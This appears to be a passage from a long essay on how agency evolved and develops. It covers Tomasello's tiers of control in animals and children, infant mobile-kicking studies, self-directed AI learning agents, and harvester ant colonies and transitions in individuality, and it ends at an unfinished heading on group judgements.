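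Passing the test shows that a rat acts on what it expects, but not that it compares options. It might consider each lever separately and press whenever the food seems good enough. Tomasello offers this kind of explanation for six-month-old babies, who tend to reach for a stuffed animal they have seen behave nicely over one that behaved less well. He suggests that the nicer one attracts them without their ever weighing the two. The same explanation could also apply to rats, so the recordings from the maze are better evidence of an executive tier than the lever presses are.

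### Apes that check what they know

Great apes compete for food with members of their own group, so it helps them to anticipate what a rival will do. In one of his experiments, which Tomasello described to Carroll, a subordinate and a dominant chimpanzee competed for food, some of which lay on the subordinate's side of a barrier, hidden from the dominant. The subordinate behaved as if it knew the dominant couldn't see that food. Tomasello had previously thought that chimpanzees understood nothing about the minds of others, and this study changed his view.

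In his typology, apes have a further tier that monitors the executive tier. It lets an ape reconsider a decision when new information arrives, or notice that it does not know enough to decide. The best-known evidence for the second ability is Josep Call and Malinda Carpenter's *Do Apes and Children Know What They Have Seen?* (2001). They hid a reward in one of two or three tubes and let chimpanzees, orangutans and two-and-a-half-year-old children choose one. Subjects watched the hiding in only some trials, but could always look into the tubes before choosing. Most of the apes and children looked more often when they had not seen where the reward went.

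According to *Human thinking, shared intentionality, and egocentric biases*, Tomasello interprets this line of research as showing that apes judge how certain they are and use that to estimate their chances of success. But an ape that doesn't remember where the food is might search until it sees some, without registering that it doesn't know.

Even if the tube task does reveal self-monitoring, results from monkeys are a problem for Tomasello's dating of it. Robert Hampton and colleagues (2004) gave rhesus monkeys a similar task, and most of them also looked before choosing when they had not seen where the food was hidden. The ancestors of these monkeys separated from ours before there were any great apes. So this ability either predates the great apes or evolved more than once.

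### Humans and shared goals

The last type of agency extends control beyond the individual. Two people who agree to hunt an antelope share a goal, and each corrects the other as well as themselves, for example by telling their partner to go round one side, keep quiet or wait to eat. Tomasello divides this development into two steps. First, early humans (his example is *Homo heidelbergensis*) formed joint agencies with individual partners. *Homo sapiens* then formed collective agencies, in which a whole cultural group shares conventions and norms. He told Carroll that collaborative hunting probably began within the last million years and cultural groups between 100,000 and 200,000 years ago.

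In his account, joint agency let people get food that nobody could get alone. Once people depended on partners for meat, they could refuse to hunt with anyone who had kept the whole catch last time, and that person might starve. Selection would then favour people who shared fairly and felt a sense of obligation. *The moral psychology of obligation* (Tomasello, 2019) describes this sense as a demanding motive, often tied to agreements, that leads people to protest when someone breaches an obligation.

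Moll (2016), in *Tension in the Natural History of Human Thinking*, argues that an earlier version of this account is circular because it explains human cooperation by evolutionary pressure to cooperate. This criticism is partly fair. Partner choice explains how cooperation could intensify once people needed one another, but the event that supposedly created this need, such as a shortage of small game, is speculative.

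Moll also objects that Tomasello has complex cooperation appear before the thinking it requires. Tomasello gave a general answer to this when replying to Carroll in another context. Suppose the insects on the ground die out and some lizards start climbing trees to find others. They climb badly at first, but longer claws are now an advantage. Clumsy cooperation could likewise have favoured people who were better at understanding their partners. This answer works as long as the first cooperation was simple, but Moll takes Tomasello to be claiming that it was more complex.

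### Children and chimpanzees in joint tasks

Chimpanzees hunt monkeys in groups. Citing the book, emptywheel's *Socially Normative Agency* reports that each chimpanzee then grabs as much meat as it can, and that the hunters do not exclude those that stayed out of the chase. Field researchers disagree about this. Christophe Boesch, who studied wild chimpanzees in Côte d'Ivoire, reported that hunters there get more meat than bystanders.

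Experiments allow a more direct comparison. Felix Warneken, Frances Chen and Tomasello (2006) had children aged 18 to 24 months and three young chimpanzees take part in four activities with an adult human. The adult stopped partway through each activity. Every child tried at least once to get the adult to rejoin, but no chimpanzee did. The chimpanzees also showed no interest in the activities that were purely social games.

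Katharina Hamann and colleagues (2011) studied how partners divide rewards, using an apparatus that gave one three-year-old more than the other. The child with more was much more likely to even out the rewards if the two had worked together for them than if they had worked separately or simply found them. Chimpanzees let a partner have food equally often whether or not the two had collaborated. In *Cooperation Requires Large Brains*, Kling quotes a related finding from Tomasello's book. If a chimpanzee gets her reward before her partner does, she takes it and leaves, while a young child in the same position stays until the partner has one too.

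A chimpanzee can fail a test for reasons unrelated to its abilities, such as having an experimenter of another species. Tomasello therefore looks for what he calls a "good negative", in which chimpanzees pass a very similar control task and children pass the test itself. In an example he gave Carroll, chimpanzees find hidden food if the experimenter reveals its location, for instance by lifting it slightly, but not if the same experimenter points to it. Human infants follow pointing easily. Since a human runs both versions, the experimenter's species cannot explain the difference. This is a good reply to the objection in the case of pointing, but it doesn't address the small sample in the 2006 study, which generalized to the species from three chimpanzees.

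*Cooperation, Cognition, and the Elusive Role of Joint Agency* (2025) considers whether wolves and dolphins that hunt in groups each make their own decisions or coordinate with one another, and casts doubt on any sharp distinction between human joint agency and what other animals do together. Researchers also disagree about norms. According to Birch, in *Refining the Skill Hypothesis*, Andrews and Westra see evidence of social norms in chimpanzees. Tomasello thinks that the last common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees had sophisticated control over its actions but no norms.

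The typology makes a human look like an ape with one more layer. Moll thinks Tomasello wavers between this view and a more radical one, on which sharing goals with others changes all human thinking, even about physical objects. Moll's example is a task in which the subject must add water to a narrow tube to float a peanut up from the bottom. Orangutans and chimpanzees have solved this, while most children under six fail. When Moll gave the task to four-year-olds, many did not realise they were supposed to manage alone and asked the adult for advice. Others were reluctant to use water because they might spill it. Only 8% succeeded unaided, but 67% did after the adult gave them teaching cues.

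So the children treated a physics puzzle as a social situation, and their failure doesn't show much about how well they understand physics. This is a good reason not to assume apes and children with the same score think in the same way. The jump from 8% to 67% is weaker evidence for Moll's larger claim, since hints help with most puzzles. To show that children are special in this respect, researchers would have to give apes comparable hints.

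### Living species as stand-ins for ancestors

Tomasello relies on living species because nobody can run experiments on the first mammals. But modern lizards are not ancestors of mammals. The two lines separated more than 300 million years ago, and lizards have kept evolving since. Squirrels are an odd choice to represent the first mammals, which lived about 200 million years ago, because squirrels are more closely related to humans than to dogs.

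Moll raises the same problem for chimpanzees, which have had at least six million years to change since their line split from ours. The common ancestor probably did not walk on its knuckles and may not have swung from branches. Lineages can also lose traits, as snakes lost their legs. Moll therefore argues that nobody can rule out that the ancestor had some early form of shared goals that chimpanzees later lost, but does not claim that this happened.

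Tomasello (2018) calls chimpanzees and bonobos "the closest thing we have" to models of that ancestor. In *Вверх по ступеням агентности*, a Russian review of the book, the anthropologist Kozintsev (2024) defends the comparison more strongly, arguing that chimpanzees are a reasonable guide because they have changed so much less than humans. He notes that the primatologist Richard Wrangham placed the common ancestor in the chimpanzees' own genus.

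Biologists can infer an ancestor's abilities better by comparing many of its descendants than by picking one species as a stand-in. If every living branch of a group has an ability, the simplest explanation is usually that they inherited it from their common ancestor, which makes it a homology. Evidence from both chimpanzees and orangutans helps researchers infer the abilities of early great apes, because the two lines separated early in great ape history. To infer the abilities of the first mammals, researchers would need to test opossums and platypuses as well as squirrels.

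An account of how agency evolved would need fish to represent the first vertebrates. *Agency as an Inherent Property of Living Organisms* finds no reason to begin with reptiles, since many fish and some invertebrates also behave in sophisticated ways. Tomasello acknowledged to Carroll that the first vertebrates were fish, but said there was little research on them. Kozintsev says amphibians and the simpler primates are also missing, and suspects that the types of agency look so distinct partly because very long periods separate the species that represent them. Tomasello agrees that the transitions were gradual.

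### One line of descent among many

Leonardo's *The Arrogant Ape* (2025), a review of a book by Webb on human exceptionalism, traces the ranking of species to Aristotle's *scala naturae*, or ladder of nature. This became the "great chain of being", which placed human reason above every other species and helped justify human dominance over nature. Kozintsev calls Tomasello's sequence a modern version that leads to humans instead of God.

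Kozintsev thinks a ladder can be legitimate even though evolution branches like a tree. If side branches leave a trunk one after another and survive, living species can show what the trunk was like at each point. But every species has a trunk leading to it. If we started from crows, the trunk would run through early vertebrates, early reptiles and dinosaurs, with mammals as an early side branch.

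Tomasello limits his claim to "creatures that were ancestral to humans". In a passage that emptywheel quotes, he says that crows and parrots have almost certainly evolved executive control like that of mammals, but separately, and that this is "a story for someone else to tell". He told Carroll that he doesn't know about insects and octopuses. His typology therefore leaves crows out rather than ranking them below squirrels.

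Ravens appear to plan. Can Kabadayi and Mathias Osvath (2017) taught ravens to open a box with a tool, took the box away, and later offered them a choice of objects. The ravens usually took the tool, even when the box did not return until 17 hours later. Bumblebees seem to meet Tomasello's test of acting flexibly toward a goal in a new situation. Olli Loukola and colleagues (2017) let bumblebees watch another bee roll the farthest of three balls to a target for a reward. The observers often used the nearest ball instead, even when it was a different colour. Octopuses off Indonesia carry halves of coconut shells across the sea floor and later shelter inside them.

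Ranking these animals with mammals would require a common scale, and it is not clear what that scale should measure. In *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence*, Barton and Barrett blame much of the confusion in comparative psychology on concepts that people developed to describe themselves. "Rational agent" is arguably one of these. *Why people are atypical agents* instead takes simple feedback-governed systems, such as insects, as the standard case of agency, and counts people as agents only by extension, as it does countries and corporations.

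Tomasello's typology is easier to defend as a history of one lineage. That history includes testable claims, such as that executive control arose with the first mammals and self-monitoring with the first great apes. The monkeys' behaviour with the tubes counts against the second claim. Crows support his idea that unpredictable surroundings and clever rivals favour executive control. He thinks the last common ancestor of crows and squirrels was a goal-directed agent without executive control. If so, crows and squirrels evolved it independently, and an animal's ancestry is an unreliable guide to what kind of agent it is.

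## How a child becomes an agent

A newborn has the same ancestry as an adult but can't plan a route or keep a promise. Each person has to develop these abilities, and psychologists look for their beginnings by giving very young babies something to control.

### The baby and the mobile

In the 1960s the psychologist Carolyn Rovee was trying to study for her exams while her six-week-old son cried. She tied the silk belt of her dress to his foot and to the mobile above him, so that his kicks shook the mobile, and he kicked more when the belt was tied (Sen and Gredebäck, 2021, *Making the World Behave*). Rovee and Rovee (1969) then tested other babies, and two-month-olds doubled or tripled their rate of kicking within a few minutes. In the version of the experiment that became standard, a ribbon connects the baby's ankle to an empty stand for three minutes, to the mobile for nine, and to the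 empty stand again for three.

One reviewer of the first paper admired the data but refused to believe them, because Jean Piaget had said babies couldn't do this. Piaget, the leading theorist of child development, had watched his two-month-old son shake some toys with his arms and attributed the movements to joy. Later experiments counted against this explanation. Joy should affect both legs, but babies kicked more with the connected leg, and when experimenters moved the ribbon to the other leg, the pattern reversed.

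But a baby could favour one leg without understanding that it is making the mobile move. If seeing the mobile move is rewarding, the baby becomes more likely to repeat whatever it did just before, which psychologists call reinforcement. *Infants and Mobiles* (Xu and Triesch, 2026) describes a "babybot", a simulated infant that Zaadnoordijk and colleagues built to learn only by reinforcement. It too came to move the limb connected to the mobile more, although it had no model of cause and effect.

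### What a baby can learn by keeping still

In *Meaning from movement and stillness*, Sloan, Jones and Kelso (2023) looked for better evidence in the details of the movements. They recorded the positions of the mobile and both feet 100 times a second for 16 babies aged three to four months. At first the mobile stayed still. Then an experimenter made it turn at times unrelated to what the baby was doing. In the third phase, which lasted up to six minutes, ribbons linked one foot to a sensor, so that stronger movements turned the mobile faster. Finally, the experimenter disconnected the foot.

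When the experimenter turned the mobile, the babies moved their feet 34% less than before. In their first minute connected to the mobile, they still moved their feet only 6.4 metres, but they reached 10.1 metres in their most active minute. After disconnection, they kept moving them at 10.3 metres a minute.

The researchers also located the moment when each baby's activity rose fastest. Among the babies whose activity rose enough to count as learning, some had a sharp rise early and others had a smaller one midway or late. One boy almost doubled his rate of movement about 95 seconds after connection. A girl who also met that standard was still speeding up gradually after six minutes.

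Most babies moved in short bursts, typically lasting about three seconds, with pauses of about two seconds between them. Sloan and her colleagues think the pauses helped the babies to discover their control. A common measure of contingency, the degree to which an outcome depends on an action, shows why:

Δ*P* = *P*(mobile moves | baby kicks) − *P*(mobile moves | baby is still)

Suppose the mobile moves during 90% of kicks. If it also moves during 90% of pauses, Δ*P* is zero and something else is probably driving it. If it never moves during pauses, Δ*P* is 0.9. A baby that kicked without stopping could not tell these cases apart. In several babies, a lull came just before the burst of activity that Sloan and colleagues interpret as the moment of discovery.

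The pauses do supply this information, but it is less clear that the babies used it. They also froze when the experimenter turned the mobile, so they may have just stopped to watch. Similarly, when a rat stops pressing a lever to eat its pellet, we don't conclude that it is testing whether the lever works. The method also finds a moment of fastest increase in any baby whose activity rises, whether or not the baby has realised anything. Sloan and colleagues compare the change to a phase transition in physics, but only some of the babies first showed the growing fluctuations that usually precede such a transition.

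The babies' behaviour after disconnection may be more revealing. Xu and Triesch cite a study that recorded brain activity in babies of three to four and a half months. Only babies whose brains showed a response typical of violated expectations also showed a marked burst of extra movement in the disconnected limb. Bednarski, Rothmaler and colleagues (2025), in *Infants in Control*, suggest that the extra kicking could instead come from frustration, because another study found it in both legs.

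Results from Tajikistan fit either view. *Effects of Gahvora Cradling on Learning, Motor Behavior, and Expression of Affect* (Karasik, Robinson and Dodojonova, 2026) reports on 26 three-month-olds who had spent most of each day since birth in cradles that bind the limbs. The infants still learned to move the mobile, so the ability doesn't depend on long practice at moving freely. After the mobile was disconnected, they kept kicking more than they had at the start and showed more distress. If they were frustrated, they must have expected the mobile to move, but they need not have known that they had been moving it.

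Bednarski and colleagues directly tested whether babies adjust their actions to circumstances. They showed 45 babies aged 6 to 10 months pictures with objects in two opposite corners, then covered each picture with a plain colour. An eye tracker followed the babies' gaze, and a small square of the cover disappeared wherever they looked. The babies looked mainly where the objects were hidden, which varied from picture to picture. This is good evidence that they could control their gaze flexibly, but weaker evidence that they understood that looking removed the cover, since remembering where an object was might be enough to make them look there.

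### Tomasello's timetable

Tomasello's *Agency and Cognitive Development* (2024) treats babies as goal-directed agents from birth. It argues that learning alone can't explain development, because if it did, children could learn anything at any age. In its account, new tiers of control mature at roughly predictable ages and determine what children can learn from experience.

On Tomasello's account, babies make only go/no-go decisions until about nine months. An eight-month-old who sees a toy disappear under a cloth pulls the cloth off. But if the baby has already found the toy under one cloth and then watches someone hide it under a second, it often reaches for the first again. Tomasello thinks the baby never compares the two cloths. But Smith, Thelen and colleagues (1999) found that babies made far fewer of these errors if they sat while searching under the first cloth and stood up before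 searching under the second. The errors may therefore come more from memory of the earlier reach than from a missing tier of control.

At 9 to 12 months, toddlers become intentional agents who can compare actions before choosing. *An agency-based model of executive and metacognitive regulation* dates reliable success with the two cloths to about 11 months. It cites, as perhaps stronger evidence, a task in which three-year-olds had to give up a small nearby reward to get a larger one further away. The children had to choose before moving, so they couldn't try one and then the other. They usually succeeded, but their age makes the result weak evidence about what happens at nine months.

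Joint agency begins at the same age. A one-year-old who points at a dog wants an adult to look at it too, and the two adjust their attention until both are looking at it. Toddlers can build a tower or get dressed with an adult in this way, but they coordinate poorly with other toddlers.

At three to four years, children become metacognitive agents, able to reconsider their own decisions. O'Madagain and colleagues (2022) let children and great apes choose where the best food was, then gave them evidence that it might be somewhere else. Five-year-olds and many apes looked again before settling on an answer, but three-year-olds did not. When the contrary evidence was another individual's choice, even the three-year-olds checked, but the apes did not. Tomasello concludes that disagreement with other people first leads children to question their beliefs.

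He is stricter here than in some of his earlier work on apes. He says the two-year-olds who looked into tubes for a hidden reward may only have felt unsure what to do, without reflecting on what they knew. By the same standard, the monkeys that passed a similar test are no longer evidence against his claim that self-monitoring began with the great apes. But the apes' success with the tubes is no longer evidence for the claim either, so it depends more on the double-checking experiment.

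Collective agency, in which children follow the conventions and norms of a group, also appears at three to four years of age. When a partner plays a game wrongly, preschoolers say what the partner "should" do. They also begin to make decisions with other children. In one task, each of two players can take a small reward alone or give it up to try for a larger one that requires both players. Four-year-olds talk to their partner before giving up the small reward, whereas chimpanzees go for the large one and hope their partner follows.

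### Does childhood repeat evolution?

In 1866 the German biologist Ernst Haeckel proposed a law, long since dropped by biologists, that an embryo passes through the adult forms of its ancestors in order. If the law applied to minds, a one-year-old would think like some adult ancestor. Haeckel's evidence included a series of arches in the neck of the human embryo, which resemble the arches that support the gills in fish. He read them as a fish stage, but they never carry working gills, and they become parts of the jaw, ear and throat. Karl Ernst von Baer had already given a better description in 1828. He said that embryos of related species look alike early on and then diverge, without resembling one another's adults.

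Tomasello makes a weaker claim, that the tiers of control mature in the order they evolved. This doesn't require a toddler with an executive tier to resemble an early mammal in any other way. The claim is plausible, but the two orders would probably match even if development preserved no trace of evolution. A tier that monitors another can't function until the lower one works, so any animal with both would probably develop the lower one first. Where parts don't depend on each other in this way, the order can change. Teeth evolved before tongues, for example, but mammals now develop the tongue first.

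Tomasello's own dates don't give a single matching sequence.

| Kind of agency | First appearance in evolution | First appearance in childhood |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directed | Early vertebrates | Birth |
| Intentional | Early mammals | 9–12 months |
| Metacognitive | Early great apes | 3–4 years |
| Joint | Early humans | 9–12 months |
| Collective | *Homo sapiens* | 3–4 years |

The three individual kinds appear in the same order in both columns, and so do the two shared kinds. However, joint agency evolved after metacognition but appears about two years before it in children. This may be because toddlers can join in shared activities that adults organise, whereas the first humans to cooperate in this way had nobody to organise the activity for them.

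### Objections to the stages

In *Rethinking Human Development and the Shared Intentionality Hypothesis*, Moll, Nichols and Mackey (2020) criticised an earlier version of Tomasello's account, which he set out in *Becoming Human* (2019). They agreed that sharing goals and attention sets humans apart, but disputed his claims about what children can do at particular ages. Tomasello replied that he accepted many of their points.

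The book held that children relate to others as "second persons", partners who owe each other respect and fair treatment, only from about age three. Moll and colleagues think this is far too late, because babies of two or three months smile and coo at people and get upset if the other person's face goes blank. This objection has limited force against the 2024 account, in which joint agency begins by 12 months. It does suggest that the change at nine months is less abrupt than Tomasello's tiers imply, although babies who exchange smiles with someone are not yet pursuing a goal together.

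Their doubts about group-mindedness matter more, because Tomasello still says collective agency begins at three to four. A three-year-old who protests that someone is playing a game wrongly may think there is a right way to play, without seeing it as the way "our" group does it. Children of this age also don't seem ready for the rivalry between groups in Tomasello's evolutionary story. In a race to thread beads, children under four or five didn't realise that they could win by taking beads their opponent needed. So there is good evidence for norms at three, but only a weak link to the tribal life of early *Homo sapiens*.

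Moll and colleagues also say that Tomasello plays down a change between four and five, when children learn to explain people's actions in terms of false beliefs. In the standard test, a child has to say where a person will look for an object that someone else moved while the person was away. Three-year-olds name the object's real location. Tomasello suggested that a new grasp of objective facts temporarily gets in their way, but two-year-olds fail the same test, so three-year-olds have not lost an ability they once had. Children in O'Madagain's study began double-checking against physical evidence at five, which also fits awkwardly with the newer account. The findings fit a gradual change from three to five at least as well as a new tier at three or four.

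### Machines that choose their own goals

Alan Turing suggested in 1950 that engineers might build a program like a child's mind and educate it. In an influential attempt to have a robot direct its own learning, Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007) put a robot dog on a baby's play mat. Its program predicted the result of each action and favoured actions for which its predictions were improving fastest. This steered it away from things it had already mastered and things too random to learn. The robot began with random movements and went on to bite and bat the toys within reach, although nobody had rewarded it for this.

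Researchers now call agents that generate and pursue their own goals "autotelic". Tomasello presented his stages at a 2023 workshop on these agents. *The SocialAI School* (Kovač, Portelas and colleagues) also draws on his work and argues that AI researchers should study the social abilities that let a child enter a culture.

Researchers have also applied similar methods to language models. In *MAGELLAN*, Gaven and colleagues (2025) had a language-model agent predict how much it would improve at each of thousands of goals in a simple text-based world, and practise those with the largest predicted improvement. It was the only agent in the comparison to master the whole range of achievable goals.

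In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had a single model invent programming problems and then try to solve them, while a computer checked the answers. If *s* is the share of attempts that succeed, the reward for inventing a problem is

1 − *s* if 0 < *s* < 1, and 0 otherwise.

The reward is therefore 0.875 for a problem that the model solves once in eight tries, and zero for one that it always or never solves. The resulting model scored slightly higher on average in coding and mathematics than similar models trained on tens of thousands of problems chosen by people. Its developers had pretrained it on human text, so unlike a baby, it did not start from scratch.

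These agents choose what to practise, but a formula written by their developers determines what counts as worth practising. The most capable agents of 2026 have even less freedom, since developers choose or design most of their training tasks. In *Generative models of living development*, Yin and Wu (2026) complain that researchers often test artificial agents as finished controllers on tasks set from outside, which leaves out the history through which events come to matter to an animal.

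The simulated infant that Xu and Triesch built comes closer to that history, though on a very small scale. For each limb, its program estimates how the mobile behaves when that limb moves and how the mobile behaves overall. It scores the limb by how much the two distributions differ, and moves high-scoring limbs more often. The program still has a built-in preference, but for having an effect of any kind rather than for a moving mobile in particular. With an added term for surprise, it also reproduces the burst of kicking after the mobile is disconnected, although the researchers chose the weight of that term to fit data from real babies.

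Xu and Triesch's model could be tested with a mobile that turns by itself and stops whenever the baby kicks with one leg. A simulated infant that finds movement rewarding kicks less with that leg, while Xu and Triesch's kicks more. If real babies also kicked more with that leg, the reward of seeing the mobile move could not be the reason. Xu and Triesch leave this experiment to future work.

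## Colonies, firms and other groups as agents

A toddler and an adult who build a tower together are two agents with a shared goal. But some biologists treat a whole ant colony as one agent, and some philosophers do the same for courts, firms and states. A group is a better candidate for agency if it adjusts in ways that serve the group and that its members' own goals don't explain. Drivers who leave a blocked motorway don't meet this condition. They turn off onto side roads until no route is much faster than another, but each driver's wish to get home explains the whole adjustment, so they are only a set of agents.

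### How a harvester ant colony regulates foraging

In *The Ant Colony's Dilemma* (2024), the biologist Deborah Gordon describes the problem facing red harvester ants in the New Mexico desert, where she has followed about 300 colonies a year since 1988. The ants eat seeds scattered by the wind and get water from the fats in them. But foragers lose water in the sun, so a colony has to use water to get water. A mature colony has about 10,000 workers and one queen, who lays the eggs but does not direct the others.

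Each forager searches until she finds a seed, which takes about 20 minutes at the busiest time of day, and carries it straight back. She drops it just inside the entrance. Whether she then goes out again depends on how often she meets other ants coming in with food. When two ants touch, each can smell from the greasy coating on the other's body whether it has been foraging. If seeds are plentiful, foragers find them sooner and return more often, so the rate of meetings reflects the food supply across the whole foraging area, even though no ant has surveyed all of it.

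Pless, Queirolo and colleagues (2015), in *Interactions Increase Forager Availability and Activity in Harvester Ants*, filmed the chamber inside the nest entrance through a sheet of glass. Ants that went out to forage had averaged 1.47 contacts per second, compared with 0.83 for ants that went back down into the nest. Ants already on their way out might pass through busier parts of the chamber, so this difference alone doesn't show that contacts make ants leave. Experiments are more convincing. When Gordon's team caught the returning foragers and kept them in a box, ants stopped leaving the nest within about three minutes. They started again once foragers had been coming back for two minutes.

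Prabhakar, Dektar and Gordon (2012), in *The Regulation of Ant Colony Foraging Activity without Spatial Information*, ran 62 trials of this kind and found a simple rule that roughly reproduces the results. It divides time into short, equal slots. Let *A* be the number of foragers returning with food in a slot, *D* the number of ants leaving, and *α* the average rate at which ants leave. In the version that the researchers simulated,

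*α*ₙ = *α*ₙ₋₁ + *cA*ₙ − *qD*ₙ₋₁,

except that *α* never falls below a small base rate. Each returning ant raises the rate by *c* because she prompts others to go. Each departing ant lowers it by *q* because fewer ants are then waiting near the entrance. The researchers set *q* at 0.05 and fitted *c* to each trial. If *c* is also 0.05, the rate holds steady when as many ants leave as return. If a lizard by the trail eats every returning forager, the rate falls by an average of 5% per slot until it reaches the base rate. Simulated departures followed the returns more closely than real departures did, so the rule leaves out some of what makes ants go or stay.

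Humidity also affects foraging. Gordon, Dektar and Pinter-Wollman (2013), in *Harvester Ant Colony Variation in Foraging Activity and Response to Humidity*, found that returning foragers had a larger effect on departures when the air was humid. An ant inside the nest can't tell how dry it is outside, but a forager who lost a lot of water on her last trip seems to be less willing to go again. Pagliara, Gordon and Leonard (2018), in *Regulation of harvester ant foraging as a closed-loop excitable system*, modelled this with equations that neuroscientists use for nerve cells. Contacts with returning foragers add to a stimulus that fades over time, and ants leave when the stimulus is high enough. In the model, foraging settles at a steady rate if the ants are sensitive enough to contacts, but stops if dry air lowers their sensitivity too far.

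*Harvester ant colonies differ in collective behavioural plasticity to regulate water loss* (Gordon, Steiner and colleagues, 2023) found that about 40% of colonies consistently cut their foraging on dry days, while about 20% never did. Workers live for only a year, so a colony can keep its pattern after all the workers that first showed it have died.

A harvester ant colony is therefore a much better candidate for agency than traffic. It adjusts its foraging to the food available and often to humidity, and the foragers' own interests don't explain why, since foragers are sterile and most of the food goes to larvae. Colonies produce new colonies, so natural selection can shape how a colony forages much as it shapes how an animal does. A colony also passes Bourrat and Barron's test for having goals, because it could maintain itself and reproduce if someone moved it to another patch of desert,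 which a lone worker could not do. Like a bacterium, though, the colony responds only to recent events, and nothing in the known mechanism compares courses of action in advance.

### How individuals become parts of larger ones

Worker ants descend from wasps that lived alone and laid their own eggs. The descendants of those wasps went through a transition in individuality, an evolutionary event in which formerly independent individuals become parts of a new one. *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (Rainey, 2026) defines such transitions as events in which the parts come to share a reproductive fate. It also discusses whether humans and AI systems could combine in this way.

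Biologists distinguish fraternal transitions, in which relatives join together, from egalitarian transitions, in which the partners are unrelated. The first animal bodies arose fraternally, from cells that stayed together after dividing, as did the first insect colonies, from daughters that stayed to help their mother. According to *Agency in the Evolutionary Transition to Multicellularity*, by Newman, Benítez and colleagues, organisms whose cells have a nucleus evolved many-celled forms in 10 to 25 separate lineages, depending on what one counts. The complex cell began with an egalitarian transition, when one microbe took in another of a very different kind. The inner microbe's descendants are the mitochondria, which supply most of a cell's energy.

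In fraternal transitions the parts help their relatives, so Hamilton's rule applies. Bourke (2023), in *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions*, writes it for a helper that raises siblings instead of offspring:

*b* × *r*(siblings) > *c* × *r*(offspring)

Here *b* counts the extra siblings raised and *c* the offspring given up. In a clone of cells, *r* is 1 for both siblings and offspring. In a family with one mother and one father, *r* is 1/2 on average for both. Either way, *r* cancels out and selection favors helping if *b* is greater than *c*.

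The biologist Jacobus Boomsma concludes from this equality that conflict played almost no part in the origin of bodies and insect colonies. Bourke agrees about bodies but not about colonies, because daughters and their mother can still disagree over who should be queen. If one daughter in an ordinary family takes over from her mother, she raises offspring related to her by 1/2, but her sisters have to raise nieces and nephews, related to them by only 1/4, instead of siblings related by 1/2. The cells of a body are clones, so it makes no genetic difference which of them reproduces. Bourke's argument is convincing, since Boomsma's equality determines when a daughter should help but leaves open whom.

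Unrelated partners can't rely on shared genes. Rainey says they need aligned reproductive interests and a joint system of inheritance. Mitochondria have both, because they reach the next generation only inside their host's egg cells.

### What keeps the parts from competing

The distant ancestors of a liver cell lived alone and divided whenever they could. Several features of animal life now keep the cells of a body from competing with one another.

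Almost every animal begins as a single cell. This bottleneck makes the body a clone, so even if a liver cell leaves no descendants, the body's eggs or sperm pass on copies of its genes. The bottleneck also limits the spread of selfish mutations. A mutant cell may do well among cooperative neighbours, but an offspring that inherits the mutation through an egg carries it in every cell, leaving no cooperative cells to exploit.

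Social amoebae lack this safeguard. When food runs out, thousands of these single cells crawl together and form a stalk with spores on top. The stalk cells die and the spores survive. Because unrelated strains can join the same stalk, a strain can gain by contributing more than its share of the spores and less than its share of the stalk.

Early in development, many animals also set aside the cells that will become eggs or sperm. However fast the other cells divide, their descendants normally die with the body.

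An insect colony starts from a family rather than a clone, so it needs more policing, in which members stop one another from reproducing. In many ants, bees and wasps, workers can lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males. If the queen has mated with many males, as a honeybee queen does, a worker is related by 1/2 to her own son, by 1/4 to her brother and by 1/8 to a half-sister's son. She therefore gains genetically by laying eggs herself, but also by destroying the eggs of most other workers. Honeybee workers eat each other's eggs, so nearly all the males in a hive are the queen's sons. Bourke argues that resolving this conflict helped some insect colonies become more complex, with greater differences between queens and workers.

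Inheriting mitochondria from only one parent, as most species do, protects the complex cell in a similar way. It prevents two unrelated mitochondrial lineages from competing inside the same cell.

It is harder to explain how the first bodies acquired such protections. Selection among bodies can't be the whole answer, because it requires bodies that already reproduce as units. Watson, Levin and Buckley (2022), in *Design for an Individual*, argue that relatedness doesn't solve the problem either, because it explains why cells in a clone cooperate but not how cells came to live in clones.

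Watson and colleagues discuss a proposal that the environment first held groups together. For example, microbes might grow in mats around separate reeds in a pond. When one mat dies, microbes from a thriving mat colonise the empty reed. The mats then compete much as bodies do, although the microbes have not evolved to form groups. Selection can then favour microbes that cooperate within a mat and, later, microbes that stay together without a reed. This explains how a transition could start without assuming its result, but it depends on suitable surroundings. They also point out that the microbes might instead evolve to leave the group.

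### Cancer

A body's cells start out genetically identical because they all descend from a single cell, a bottleneck, but they acquire mutations as they divide. A human body has about 30 trillion cells. If a mutation lets one of them keep dividing despite signals to stop, its descendants begin to outnumber their neighbours. Further mutations may help them to spread or to escape the immune system. This is natural selection within a single body, and it favours cells that harm that body. Policing stops most of these cells, since damaged cells usually destroy themselves and immune cells kill many of the rest. Cancer develops when a lineage gets past these defences.

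Most tumours die with their host and leave no descendants, but Rainey describes some that spread from one animal to another as living cells: a venereal tumour in dogs, a facial tumour in Tasmanian devils and several cancers in shellfish. Each of these lineages began with the cells of one animal and has since evolved on its own, much as a parasite does. So the transition from cells to bodies can sometimes be reversed, with a cell's descendants becoming individuals in their own right again.

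### Watson's criterion

The computer scientist Richard Watson, writing in the journal *Biological Theory*, argues that a whole is more of an agent than its parts if it forgoes short-term gains that the parts would take, and so obtains larger gains in the long term. Healthy cells, for example, forgo a short-term gain that a cancer cell takes. Parts that respond only to immediate advantage can get stuck, like a ball that rolls down a bumpy slope and stops in the first dip, even if there is a much deeper one beyond the next ridge. Their connections with other parts can push them over the ridge.

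Watson adds that this ability has to belong to the whole, not to one clever part or a designer. This is possible if experience changes how the parts affect one another, even when nothing rewards the whole system for those changes.

A liver cell that stops dividing when the liver reaches the right size fits the criterion well, because it limits the growth of its own lineage and the body gets a working liver as a result. *The collective intelligence of evolution and development* (Watson and Levin, 2023) gives a more striking example of cells acting together. About eight cells normally form the wall of a newt's kidney tubule. If the cells are abnormally large, fewer of them make a tubule of the same width, and at the largest sizes a single cell bends around on itself to form the wall. The cells reach the same outcome under different conditions, and that outcome is a property of the tubule.

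The harvester ants are a less clear case. A colony that forages less on dry days gives up food now, and Gordon's earlier work found that such colonies produce more offspring colonies. But a forager who stays inside also avoids drying out, so she might have stayed in even if she had been acting only for herself. Applying the criterion requires knowing what the parts would do on their own, which is hard to establish when they can't survive alone. Egg-laying is a better test for insects, because a honeybee worker gains by laying eggs and policing largely prevents it.

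### List and Pettit on groups that form judgements

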